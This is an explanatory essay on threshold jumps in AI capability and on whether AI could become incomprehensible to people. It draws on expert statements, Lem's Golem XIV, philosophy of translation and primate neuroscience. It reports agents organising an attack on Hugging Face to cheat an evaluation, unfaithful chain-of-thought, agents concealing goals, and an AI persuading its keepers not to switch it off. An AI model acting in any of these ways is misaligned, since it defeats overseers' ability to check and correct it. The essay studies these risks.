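# Sudden jumps in AI capability, and whether an AI system could stop being able to communicate with people

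## What the claim says and how communication could fail

Most of the best-known artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the 2020s are built around a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. People give these systems instructions and get answers in ordinary language. Developers also supervise them partly by reading what a system wrote on its way to an answer and checking whether it was doing what they asked. Some technologists and researchers expect this to stop working. They think a learning system could cross a threshold of intelligence and then behave in a fundamentally different way, perhaps so different that it no longer talks to people or that people can no longer understand it.

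The strongest version of the claim is that a system's abilities grow at a fairly steady rate until it reaches a certain level of intelligence, then jump, and that beyond that level communication between the system and people breaks down. This combines two separate claims. The first is that capability jumps at a threshold. Capability means what a system can do when someone asks it and sets it up well, and researchers usually measure it with a test score. The second claim is that communication with people fails at that threshold.

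A sudden jump in capability and a loss of communication could each happen without the other. A system might go from school algebra to research mathematics in a week and still write up its theorems in clear English, perhaps communicating even better than before. Another might improve by the same small amount every month while the notes it writes for itself get a little shorter and more private each time, until nobody else can follow them.

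Developing a private vocabulary does not seem to take much intelligence either. In 2025, City St George's, University of London, reported that groups of language models settle on their own naming conventions. The result held for four models, including Llama-2-70b-Chat, which is several generations old. Facebook's 2017 negotiating chatbots, whose English deteriorated during training, were weaker still. The superintelligent computer that falls silent is from a work of fiction, Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*.

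### Who has made the claim

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has discussed the subject several times, in changing terms. In Noema's *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*, an interview from the later part of the Biden presidency, Schmidt talked about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own over many steps. Schmidt said "some believe" that agents will develop a language for talking to each other, and that people will then not understand what the models are doing. The interview also raised the question of whether to pull the plug. Schmidt expected this world within five years, but expected it to arrive gradually, without a sudden jump: "There won't be one day when we realize 'Oh, my God.'"

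In December 2024 Schmidt made the other half of the claim, without mentioning language. He told ABC News that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Fortune, 2024).

The fullest version comes from an on-stage interview on 11 April 2025, which the conference organisation TED released as *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025). According to the transcript in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, Schmidt asked the audience to imagine that they were all agents working in English, and that one of them decided it would be more efficient to invent a computer language. "The correct answer is unplug you, right?" Schmidt said, because people need to be able to watch. Schmidt then listed other points at which the industry would want to unplug a system, such as direct access to weapons, or recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the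 research that produces better AI systems) that people cannot control. The private language and self-improvement are therefore separate reasons to unplug a system, and either could arise without the other. Schmidt also said that agents typically speak English to one another at present. By July 2025 the idea had been reduced to a short warning. The Indian Sun (2025) reported it as being about "the day" agents begin speaking a language people can't understand, although Schmidt had earlier ruled out a single day.

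Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, spoke more tentatively in One Decision's podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (24 July 2025). He said that things would get "more scary" if AIs developed "their own internal languages for talking to each other". He also said that models now write out their reasoning in English before they answer, so people can see what a model is thinking, even when the thoughts are terrible. But he added that "I wouldn't be surprised if they developed their own language for thinking", and in that case people would have no idea what the models were thinking.

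Hinton gave no threshold for this, and he did not expect the machines to stop talking to people. Asked whether people could simply switch a dangerous AI off, he said an AI more intelligent than people would talk to whoever controlled the switch and would be very persuasive. In this picture, the system gets better at conversation while people lose the ability to follow its private thinking.

The closest recent statement to the full claim is testimony that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, gave to a United States Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, put the chance that companies automate all AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. People would then resemble the board of directors of a company staffed by AIs, with "everything" happening "faster and faster", and would depend on AI-written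 explanations to know what was going on. Kokotajlo said that reading models' written reasoning had given people a decent view of their thoughts for a few years, but "this golden era seems to be coming to an end". The testimony covers both parts of the claim, acceleration and lost insight, but does not depend on a sharp threshold for either. The AIs it describes keep explaining themselves to people throughout, and the worry is that nobody could check the explanations.

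### Three ways to measure a jump

A jump, or discontinuity, is a gain much larger than expected from the earlier trend. That trend can be measured over calendar time, from one month's best system to the next; over scale, meaning the size of a model, its training data and the computation used to train it; or over training steps, the many small adjustments by which a single model learns. The same results can look sudden on one of these axes and smooth on another, so anyone describing a jump needs to say which axis they are using.

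Take an invented developer that releases four models, with computation standing in for scale.

| Release | Training computation | Doublings since the first model | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 1 unit | 0 | 20 |
| July, year 1 | 2 units | 1 | 25 |
| January, year 2 | 4 units | 2 | 30 |
| July, year 2 | 128 units | 7 | 55 |

The fourth model's score is a jump over calendar time. Scores had risen 5 points every half-year, so the trend predicted 35, but the model scored 55. The result fits the trend over scale, because each doubling of computation still added 5 points and the developer paid for five doublings at once.

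Suppose the developer had also tested the fourth model during training, and its score was about 10 for the first nine tenths of the steps, then climbed to 55 in the last tenth. That is a jump over training steps. The line over scale is still straight, because it includes only the scores of finished models.

A jump in capability over calendar time is the weakest support for a claim about a threshold of intelligence, because buying enough computer chips can produce one. A jump over scale is closer to what the claim needs, because it would mean that the same added resources suddenly produced far more ability than before. A jump over training steps concerns how one network learned, and is the most likely to catch a developer unprepared in the middle of a training run.

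Schmidt and Kokotajlo are both describing how quickly AI improves in calendar time. In the TED interview, Schmidt described a company with 1,000 programmers that creates a million AI programmers. Its rate of improvement then rises so steeply that a rival six months behind never catches up. That would matter enormously, but a curve can steepen smoothly without a jump. Whether there is a jump depends on whether the earlier trend was already bending upwards.

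### How a language model learns to write

Whether a model's language is likely to stay human depends a good deal on how developers make the model. They start with a neural network, which consists of many simple connected units and learns by changing the strengths of the connections, and a very large collection of text, most of it written by people. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers then train the network to predict each token from the ones before it.

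The network predicts the next token by giving every possible token a probability. The training procedure takes the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that came next and computes the loss, a measure of error, as −ln *p*. If the text reads "the cat sat on the mat", the loss at "mat" is about 0.69 if the network gave that token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The procedure then adjusts the network's connections so that the loss would have been slightly lower, and repeats this across the whole collection of training text. To write, the finished network picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

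This stage ties a model closely to human language. The model learns to predict text written by people, so its loss rises wherever its predictions differ from what people write, and would be very high if it predicted a private code instead.

Reinforcement learning comes next, and it instead rewards outcomes, such as a correct answer, without prescribing the words used to reach them. The model tries, usually many times, to solve a problem whose answer a program can check, and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers of reasoning models let the model write at length before it answers, in text called its chain of thought. This helps because every token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, as a person does with long division on paper.

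Schmidt gave interviews both before and after the change. In the Noema interview, Schmidt described language models as predictors of the next word and concluded that "we're not talking about high intelligence here". By April 2025, Schmidt was saying that reinforcement learning had given such systems the ability to plan, and pointed to two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

Two chains of thought can reach the same correct answer, one in tidy English and the other in a jumble of abbreviations from three languages. If the reward depends only on the answer, both receive the same reward. A model enters this stage with habits it learned from human text, and since the reward doesn't favour the jumble either, its English may last a long time. But this reward does nothing to preserve it. If the developer also penalises length, for example, shorthand receives a higher reward. A developer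 can counter this by rewarding readable wording. The usual name for a gradual departure from ordinary language under this kind of training is language drift.

An early OpenAI experiment suggests how vocabulary develops when only the task shapes it, though its agents were far simpler than language models. The agents had to refer to landmarks in a small simulated world, and some invented terms for a landmark's position, such as "top-most". The researchers thought these terms would cause trouble in a world with a different layout, so they removed the shared coordinate grid, and the agents switched to naming landmarks by colour. The agents' vocabulary depended on what was useful in their environment.

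### Four kinds of failure

"Communication fails" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for the next.

The simplest way communication could fail is inability, where the system cannot produce intelligible language. A chess program, for example, can play superbly but has no means of forming a sentence. To show that a system that once could write has lost the ability, researchers would have to prompt it well, reward plain explanations, train it briefly on examples, and still get nothing readable. If a little training brought the language back, the ability had probably been there all along. In a language model, true inability would mean that later training had erased most of what the model learned in the first stage.

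Silence is different because the system can speak but does not. For example, it might return an empty page when someone asks a question it could easily answer. A software fault could produce the same result, so evidence for silence also requires observing that the same system is fluent in some other setting, perhaps with other agents or after a change in its instructions. The evidence would also have to rule out the possibility that the developer trained the system to decline.

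In the third case, incomprehension, the system communicates but people cannot understand it. For example, Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, ran groups of agents together in simulated towns for days and weeks, and Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) printed some of what they wrote. An agent built on a DeepSeek model wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". An agent built on an Anthropic model described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". Emergence could read every message, but its executive chair, Satya Nitta, concluded that being able to observe a system is not the same as being able to understand it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026).

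Confusion on a first reading is only weak evidence that communication has failed, though. Once readers know that "cold hands" means independent reviewers, they can see that the second sentence is about a document that improved each time somebody checked it. A fair test would give capable readers time, context and a glossary, then check whether they could say what the agents had agreed or predict what the agents would do next. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science who has studied shared vocabularies for twenty years, urges similar caution. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli (2026) points out that nobody has shown that the Emergence agents invented a whole new language or deliberately hid their conversations, and Emergence ran each of its eight worlds only once.

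A larger study by Baronchelli and Henry Price, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), followed in December. It traced newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages from simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. The agents coined many names, but few caught on. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names did better. In follow-up experiments, separate populations settled on different conventions, so an outsider who had learned one group's terms would presumably have to learn the next group's from scratch. These terms are more or less slang, which people can learn, but it is less clear whether they can learn it fast enough to supervise thousands of agents.

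Strange wording is also a poor guide to danger. Baronchelli describes an incident in which agents undergoing evaluation at OpenAI found a shared message board and used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the hope of cheating the evaluation. On the board, the agents developed agreed meanings for words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP". Investigators could reconstruct these conventions afterwards, and found that some agents had recognised the attack as wrong but joined in anyway. A rule to unplug agents once their language becomes unintelligible would probably not have stopped the attack.

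In the last failure, mismatch, the text is readable but doesn't reflect the computation that produced the answer. For example, a model might write out a careful calculation when it really took the answer from a leaked answer key. Legibility is how well a reader can follow a text, and faithfulness is how well written reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can't establish faithfulness by reading alone, so they have to intervene. They can plant a hint in the question and check whether the answer follows the hint while the reasoning never mentions it. They can also alter a step in the written reasoning. If the answer stays the same however they change the steps, the model probably wasn't relying on them.

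Mismatch can involve an intent to deceive, though it need not. At the Senate hearing where Kokotajlo testified, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, warned that capable agents with the wrong goals could conceal them. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn's proposed remedies included human-readable logs of models' chains of thought. Such logs would help against incomprehension, but they would help against mismatch only as far as the logged reasoning is faithful. The machine Hinton imagines, which talks its keepers out of using the off switch, would be entirely understandable to them.

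## Golem XIV: a fictional computer that falls silent, and whether a mind could be untranslatable

Golem XIV is a military computer in a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. It becomes more intelligent than the people who built it, lectures to them for several years and then stops talking. The first part came out in 1973, and Lem's *Lecture XLIII* (1981) completed the story. The story is useful here because Lem worked out in some detail why a greater intelligence might fall silent, though it is not evidence of what real machines will do. Several of his reasons also appear in the philosophical debate over whether a mind could be too different from human minds for people to understand.

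### What happens in the book

The whole story appears in English in *Imaginary Magnitude*, where Lem presents it as a scholarly edition from 2047. The edition has a foreword by a scientist called Irving Creve, a hostile introduction by a retired general, two of the computer's lectures and an afterword by Creve's colleague Richard Popp. Readers therefore learn about Golem only from Golem itself or from characters who disagree about it.

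In the story, the United States spends decades trying to build a machine that can direct its entire military strategy. *Potwór z Massachusetts* (Bereś, 2015) calls this machine an electronic commander for total war. Engineers stop constructing each generation by hand and let new designs evolve inside a national computer network, which produces sixty-five generations in about a decade. But Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence, and its owners dismantle it. Golem XIV tells a meeting of officers and experts that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it maintains this stance when they threaten to dismantle it too. A newer and more powerful machine, Honest Annie, receives nine months of education and then stops responding to anyone.

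The Pentagon eventually lends both machines permanently to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Golem talks to researchers and invited guests. Creve explains that he can't publish most of what it says, either because nobody alive would understand it or because only specialists could. A few hours after Lecture XLIII, in the middle of the night, Golem draws 90% of its permitted power for nine minutes. Both machines then stop using electricity, and Golem never speaks again. Investigators later find internal damage, and most of them think the machines caused it so that nobody could revive them.

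In its last lecture, Golem says it holds back its own development mainly because it has reached a crossroads, where taking one route upwards would mean giving up an enormous number of others. Any duty to its audience comes second. Summaries of the book often say instead that Golem holds back so that it can go on talking to people, and they tend to leave its final silence unexplained. Popp thinks the last lecture was a farewell that gave Golem's reasons, although he admits that his evidence is circumstantial.

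### Chain reactions and zones of silence

The story includes both a jump in capability and a loss of communication, and its characters propose two different mechanisms for the jump.

The general describes a threshold between machines that can improve themselves and machines that can't, and compares it with the critical mass of uranium. Suppose a million atoms split at the start, and each atom that splits causes, on average, *k* more to split. With *k* = 0.9, only about 27 atoms are splitting after 100 generations. With *k* = 1.1, the number is almost 14 billion. In AI research, *k* would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, so a modest rise in *k* could make research self-sustaining when it would otherwise have died out.

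This is a reasonable argument for a threshold, but it supports only part of the claim. Just above the critical value, growth starts slowly and speeds up without a sudden jump over calendar time, and the mechanism has nothing to do with language.

Golem says that a growing mind enters "zones of silence", where its old abilities fail before any new ones work. The mind then comes out different in kind, gets stuck, or falls apart. This would be a jump over scale, because what increases is the size and power of a single mind. The factory had rejected Golem XIII for a "schizophrenic defect", but Golem says it had climbed higher than Golem XIV and then got stuck in one of these zones.

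Golem supports the idea with an analogy to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind, if it is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Golem likens these statements to islands that nobody can reach step by step from the mainland, and claims that evolution cannot reach some forms of intelligence for the same reason. But a mathematician can make one of these statements provable by adding a single axiom. The enlarged system will still leave other true statements unprovable, so there is always a stronger system to move to, but the theorem gives no reason to think that moving to it takes a leap. Golem admits that it doesn't know why the barriers exist.

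### Why the machines stop talking

Some of Golem's silences are refusals. The instructions for new visitors warn that it may ignore a question, pass over an illogical remark or end a session without explanation. It speaks fluently before and afterwards, so it is clearly refusing to speak rather than unable to.

Golem talks more about incomprehension. In its early days at MIT, its speech would suddenly become too difficult for anyone to follow, which the staff called its "disappearance" or "escape". It learned to stay within what its listeners could grasp. Piekutowski points out in *To Hear the Other* that Golem consciously adjusts its way of speaking to a human audience, but the lecture halls gradually empty anyway. Golem thinks such adjustment has limits. It argues that when the gap in intellect becomes vast, the stronger party can no longer convey anything that really matters to it, so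 it chooses to fall silent because it knows how much meaning simplifying would destroy.

The adjustment also creates a mismatch between Golem's speech and its mind. Golem displays emotions to help people understand it accurately, while telling them that nothing inside it corresponds to those emotions. It also states conclusions without supporting them, because the proofs won't fit into human language. Borkowski, in *Sztuczna inteligencja a problem języka i tekstu*, asks whether the lecture and the sermon, the old forms Golem returns to, are just the best of the imperfect means available. If they are, the words people can follow are a poor guide to the reasoning behind them. Golem is at least open about this, though earlier it told nobody that it was taking over its own construction from its builders.

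Honest Annie is harder to classify. It and Golem communicate somehow, but never in a human language, so nobody can tell whether Annie has lost the ability to talk to people or just doesn't want to. Popp leans towards indifference, and thinks people are like flies to Annie, which ignores them until they interfere. Golem's account points more towards inability, since each passage upwards is irreversible and Annie has reached a place from which people "can hear nothing".

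Golem's last silence could be either of these, or it could mean that the machine broke. Popp doesn't know whether Golem moved on to something higher or perished in the attempt. Some of the reasons he finds for its departure would apply even to a machine that everyone understood perfectly. A much more powerful mind would be too hot for the Earth, and Golem estimates that one at the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it. Golem also thinks it is futile to help people who resist help.

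Even in the novel, intelligence alone doesn't make Golem fall silent. It is already far more intelligent than its listeners throughout the six years it talks to them. It stops only because Lem gives it a motive to, and a machine with a different motive might have kept lecturing.

### A sentence that takes 135 years to say

Another piece in the same volume, a mock advertisement for an encyclopedia of the future, describes "metalangs", languages that computers build by compressing long descriptions into single words. People do this too when they say "drive-in" instead of describing a business that customers can use without leaving their cars. In principle, every sentence in a metalang has an equivalent in ordinary language. But the equivalent of one sentence in Golem's main language would take about 135 years to say, which is more than ten billion words at 150 words a minute, day and night.

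Lem has the encyclopedia treat the 135-year sentence as only a practical obstacle, which somebody with a long enough life could overcome. It also mentions a paradox of Golem's, most of which is "fundamentally untranslatable" into any human language or any mathematical or logical notation, so no amount of time would help a person understand it.

Even the practical obstacle is weaker than it seems, because people rarely learn a difficult idea from its full definition. A student learns what a limit is, uses limits to learn what a derivative is, and after that needs only the word "derivative". The encyclopedia argues that someone must understand a definition before shortening it, so nobody could shorten one that takes longer than a lifetime to hear. This is true only if the definition can't be split into parts that people can learn separately and build on. Some ideas may be like that, but the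 length of a definition doesn't show that it can't be split.

### Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages

In December 1973, the year in which the first part of *Golem XIV* appeared, the American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a lecture arguing that people could make no sense of a language that was wholly untranslatable. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, was criticising the view that different peoples or periods might have entirely different systems of concepts. He accepted that translation is sometimes hard. His target was the idea of a language from which nobody could translate any significant part. The argument has eight steps:

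1. Systems of concepts go with languages. Speakers whose languages translate into each other can share one system, so a wholly alien system would need a wholly untranslatable language.
2. To treat an activity as speech is to credit the speaker with many precise beliefs and intentions. Anyone who makes an assertion presents themselves as believing it, and intends to.
3. An observer is unlikely to identify such precise beliefs without translating the speaker's words. To recognise an untranslatable language, the observer would therefore need some other sign that it was a language.
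4. Philosophers have suggested two such signs. Perhaps a language is whatever organises the world or people's experience of it, or perhaps it is whatever fits the evidence.
5. Organising requires separate things to organise. Someone can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself while leaving its contents alone. A language that sorted the things people already pick out would be very like their own.
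6. A theory that fits all the evidence there could ever be is just a true theory. The sign of an alien system of concepts would therefore be a language whose sentences are largely true but untranslatable.
7. People have no grasp of truth in a foreign language apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth to yield statements of this kind: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of the statement translates the first.
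8. An observer who can't translate therefore can't tell whether the sentences are largely true, and has no ground for calling the activity a language.

Davidson also considered a much shorter argument, that any evidence that people can't interpret an activity is equally evidence that it isn't speech. He thought the conclusion was right but didn't want to assume it, because that would amount to making translatability part of the definition of a language.

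One objection Davidson discussed is close to Golem's situation. Suppose people can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Plutonian would then seem to be untranslatable. Davidson asked how anyone would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian told them so, they would have to wonder whether they had translated the Saturnian's words correctly.

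This reply is less convincing when the go-between is Golem. Golem speaks its listeners' language, and they can check what it tells them on many other subjects, so they have some reason to believe it if it reports that it communicates with Annie. They could also test this by giving Annie a random number and seeing whether Golem can report it. If it could, a message must have got through, even if no one could translate it. Davidson could fairly answer that a message isn't yet a language, since the wire from a thermostat carries information too. His argument would survive, but anyone trying to supervise the two machines would still need to know what the message contained.

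Whether translation can partly fail is a separate question. Davidson thought that an interpreter has to start by assuming that a speaker is right about most things. If someone with good eyesight and a clear view of a ketch calls it a yawl, a similar two-masted boat, the sensible conclusion is that this person uses the word "yawl" differently. Failures of translation make sense against a background of successful translation, and Davidson held that nothing then settles whether a remaining difference is in people's concepts or in their beliefs. But the remaining differences can be important however much the speakers share. Golem and its audience can agree about cows and the rules of bridge even if the audience can't understand the subjects most important to Golem.

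Other philosophers have questioned the link between translation and understanding. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science and one of Davidson's targets, later distinguished translating a language from learning it. A historian can learn to use the terms of an abandoned theory of chemistry without finding a modern word for each of them. People might likewise learn an alien language as children learn their first, even if English had no equivalents for its words. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples to his inference that if there are no untranslatable languages, there are no alternative conceptual schemes.

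### Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), objected that this way of thinking makes what exists depend on human abilities. He pointed out that people with a permanent mental age of nine can't understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like that, relativity would still be true, though nobody could conceive of it. Nagel then imagined higher beings whose understanding exceeds that of ordinary people in the same way. Those beings could correctly say that humans can't understand some aspects of the world. That would be true even if the beings didn't exist, because it concerns only people and the world.

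Nagel and Davidson may both be right, since they are partly answering different questions. Nagel's argument is about what could be true, and Davidson's is about what anyone could have grounds to judge. A philosopher among the nine-year-olds could correctly suspect that some truths were beyond them all without being able to name one.

A child who can't follow relativity at nine may well manage it at nineteen, so the comparison applies to a superintelligent machine only if we assume that the human limit is permanent. Golem makes this assumption openly when it warns people that they will become like children who never grow up if they rely on a higher intelligence.

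Even with that assumption, the comparison doesn't imply that Golem would fall silent. Adults talk to nine-year-olds constantly and can give them the gist of many things they aren't ready to understand fully. Golem should be better at this than any adult, since it can model its listeners well enough to predict what they will say. Nagel's example therefore suggests long, lopsided conversations with some subjects missing, which is roughly what happens at MIT until Golem leaves.

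### McGinn, Deutsch and the limits of human understanding

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the idea of a permanent limit more precise in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn argued that people are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness, because introspection gives them access only to consciousness, perception gives them access only to the brain, and no concept they can build from either will let them understand the link. In his view, the link might be unremarkable, and another kind of mind might understand it easily.

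The comparison with other animals makes it plausible that some problems are closed to human minds, but it doesn't show which ones. A problem that has gone unsolved for centuries may be closed to us or just very hard, and people working on it would have trouble telling which. McGinn's argument also depends on human ways of forming concepts being more or less fixed. Writing, algebra and computers have already extended them a long way, so anyone who claims there is a limit has to explain why new tools won't move it.

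In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can come to understand anything that any mind can explain. Part of his case comes from the theory of computation. Given enough memory and time, one simple kind of computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, and so can a person with enough paper. He concludes that a superior mind would be ahead only in speed and memory, and machines can give people more of both. He regards the idea that something would still be beyond them as an appeal to the supernatural.

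The claim about computation is correct, but a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. A patient person could work through a chess program by hand, one instruction at a time, and beat a grandmaster without learning why any of the moves was good. To get from universal computation to universal explanation, Deutsch also has to assume that human creativity can always turn such a procedure into an explanation people can grasp, which may be true but doesn't follow from anything about computers.

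The condition "given enough time" also matters in practice. According to the visitors' instructions, Golem thinks more than a million times as fast as a person. At a million times, a person would need about 114 years without sleep to do an hour of Golem's thinking. Even if Deutsch is right about what people can eventually understand, they would still be unable to check Golem's decisions within a few hours.

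Golem's view lies between Deutsch's and McGinn's. Golem tells people they may learn without limit, "but only in a human way". These claims are compatible because an endless list can still leave things out. Someone who counts 2, 4, 6 and so on can continue forever without reaching 7. Endless human progress would therefore not refute McGinn. But closure doesn't explain Golem's silence, because a higher intelligence could still tell people results they can use, which Golem calls the fruits of knowledge without the knowledge.

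### Chess and subjects without a boundary

How serious the problem is depends partly on the subject. Chess has fixed rules, a finite number of positions and an agreed way to decide who has won. Even the best program usually has only a few dozen legal moves to choose from, and a puzzled player can try the alternatives against it and see what goes wrong. Researchers have also taught grandmasters some of the concepts of one superhuman program. People can therefore follow most superhuman chess, but not all of it. Computers have worked out perfect play for positions with seven or fewer pieces, and some forced wins take more than 500 moves, with long stretches in which even strong players can't see a plan.

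Mathematics, science and politics may have no such boundary. A mathematician can define a new object, define others in terms of it and carry on indefinitely. Science and politics don't even have a fixed list of permitted moves. A more capable system could keep adding concepts that nobody else had. Lem leaves open whether this could continue for ever. According to the mock encyclopedia, nobody knows whether the series of metalangs ends, while Golem believes that physics as people know it limits intelligence.

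The lack of a boundary doesn't by itself put a system beyond human understanding. People already deal with others who know far more than they do about open-ended subjects, and they rely on teaching, summaries and tests of results. But they have to be able to learn new concepts as fast as they need them. Suppose a system introduces ten important concepts a week and the people supervising it can learn two. After a year they are 416 concepts behind, even though every concept is translatable and the system's abilities have never jumped. They could catch up only by slowing the system down or having it spend much more of its time teaching.

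## Humans and other apes: a precedent for a jump and for a communication gap

People who expect a very intelligent machine to become incomprehensible often point to chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and is similarly organized, yet humans have language and science, and they decide how much forest chimpanzees get to live in. Chimpanzees can't follow a discussion of any of this, even when it is about them. The argument is that if a threefold difference in size produced this gap, a machine only modestly more intelligent than people might leave people in the chimpanzees' position.

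Unlike Golem's silence, the gap between people and chimpanzees is real, and scientists have measured parts of it.

### A larger primate brain

Neuroscientists long treated the human brain as an exception among mammals. Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her laboratory checked this by turning brain tissue into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and counting how many came from neurons. In rodents, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. In primates, the power is about 1.06, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 11 times as heavy.

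The scaling rule for primate brains predicts that a 1.5 kg brain would have 93 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009) reported in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that the human brains her group examined had 86 billion on average, while a 1.5 kg rodent brain would have only 12 billion. She concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) uses the same approach to estimate 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

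The number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that does much of the thinking, matters as well as the total. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but only 5.6 billion of them were in the cortex. Humans have about 16 billion there, gorillas 9 billion and chimpanzees 6 to 7 billion, according to the Neuroscience News article *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark of the Human Brain*. The human cortex has the same layers as that of other great apes and similar proportions of each cell type, according to the review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*.

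These figures are uncertain. The figure of 86 billion comes from four men's brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five women's brains and got an average of 67 billion. The close match with the prediction may be partly luck. But even the lowest plausible human average, about 61 billion, is more than twice the estimate for a chimpanzee, so the analogy doesn't depend on the exact count.

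### Was there a jump?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since at least 2008 that AI could improve abruptly, and human evolution is one of his main pieces of evidence. Natural selection changes brains in small steps, but somewhere between the ancestors of apes and modern people, adding more of much the same neural machinery led to far greater abilities, eventually including the ability to build spacecraft. This would be a jump over scale, where scale is the number of neurons rather than the number of computer chips.

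Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts offer some support for a jump. Gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans have about three times as many as gorillas, but only humans developed science. She suggests that because neurons work in combination, ability might grow exponentially with their number, or might even cross a threshold. This is speculation, and three species are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep curve.

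*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) makes the stronger claim that human and animal minds differ in kind, and not only in degree as Charles Darwin thought. It argues that other animals lack most of the human ability to reason about relations between relations. For example, a person can match two identical cups with two identical shoes because both pairs share the relation "same", even though a cup looks nothing like a shoe. Penn and colleagues think this difference affects nearly every area of thought, and that language and culture alone can't explain it.

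One reply, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), is that the gap looks like a break because all the closely related species are extinct. Herculano-Houzel's estimates, which rely on skull capacity for the extinct species, suggest what is missing:

| Group | Estimated neurons (billions) |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 28 |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 |
| Early *Homo* | 50–60 |
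| *Homo erectus* | 62 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 |
| Modern humans | 86 |

Brains therefore grew in stages over millions of years. Abilities need not have grown in step with them, so the table doesn't rule out a threshold. But neuron numbers probably don't explain the most striking differences between human and chimpanzee achievements. Neanderthals had about as many neurons as modern people. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and modern science a few centuries ago, so most of the visible gap in achievements opened up without further brain growth.

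### What culture added

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance mainly to knowledge that has built up over many generations and that no individual could work out alone. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers were no less intelligent than the local people, who lived on a fern called nardoo, but they didn't know how to prepare it safely. They grew weaker despite eating plenty of it, and most of them died. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, likewise attributes much of the human advantage to people's ability to share and keep innovations.

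A small model shows how this could turn a slight difference in ability into a huge gap. Suppose each generation discovers 100 useful things and also keeps a fraction *f* of what the previous generation knew. Its knowledge eventually levels off at 100/(1 − *f*), which is 100 things with *f* = 0, 1,000 with *f* = 0.9, and 10,000 with *f* = 0.99. The modest improvement in copying from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the final amount by ten. But the difference takes many generations to appear. After ten generations, the groups with *f* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.99 know about 650 and 960 things, and an observer watching from one generation to the next would never see a jump.

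Culture may even have helped supply the energy for the larger brain. Herculano-Houzel estimates that modern humans have 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain, and that these need an extra 360 kilocalories a day. She thinks cooking, which people learn from one another, may have made this possible, since cooked food yields far more energy than raw food.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives another reason to doubt that human evolution is a good guide to AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor in arguing for gradual progress. In a 2018 post, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, Christiano pointed out that chimpanzee evolution "is not primarily selecting for making and using technology", or for doing science or accumulating culture. Chimpanzees that find fruit and get on with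 their group have more offspring. Simple changes that would make chimpanzees far better at technology could therefore fail to spread for millions of years, then spread quickly once conditions made them useful.

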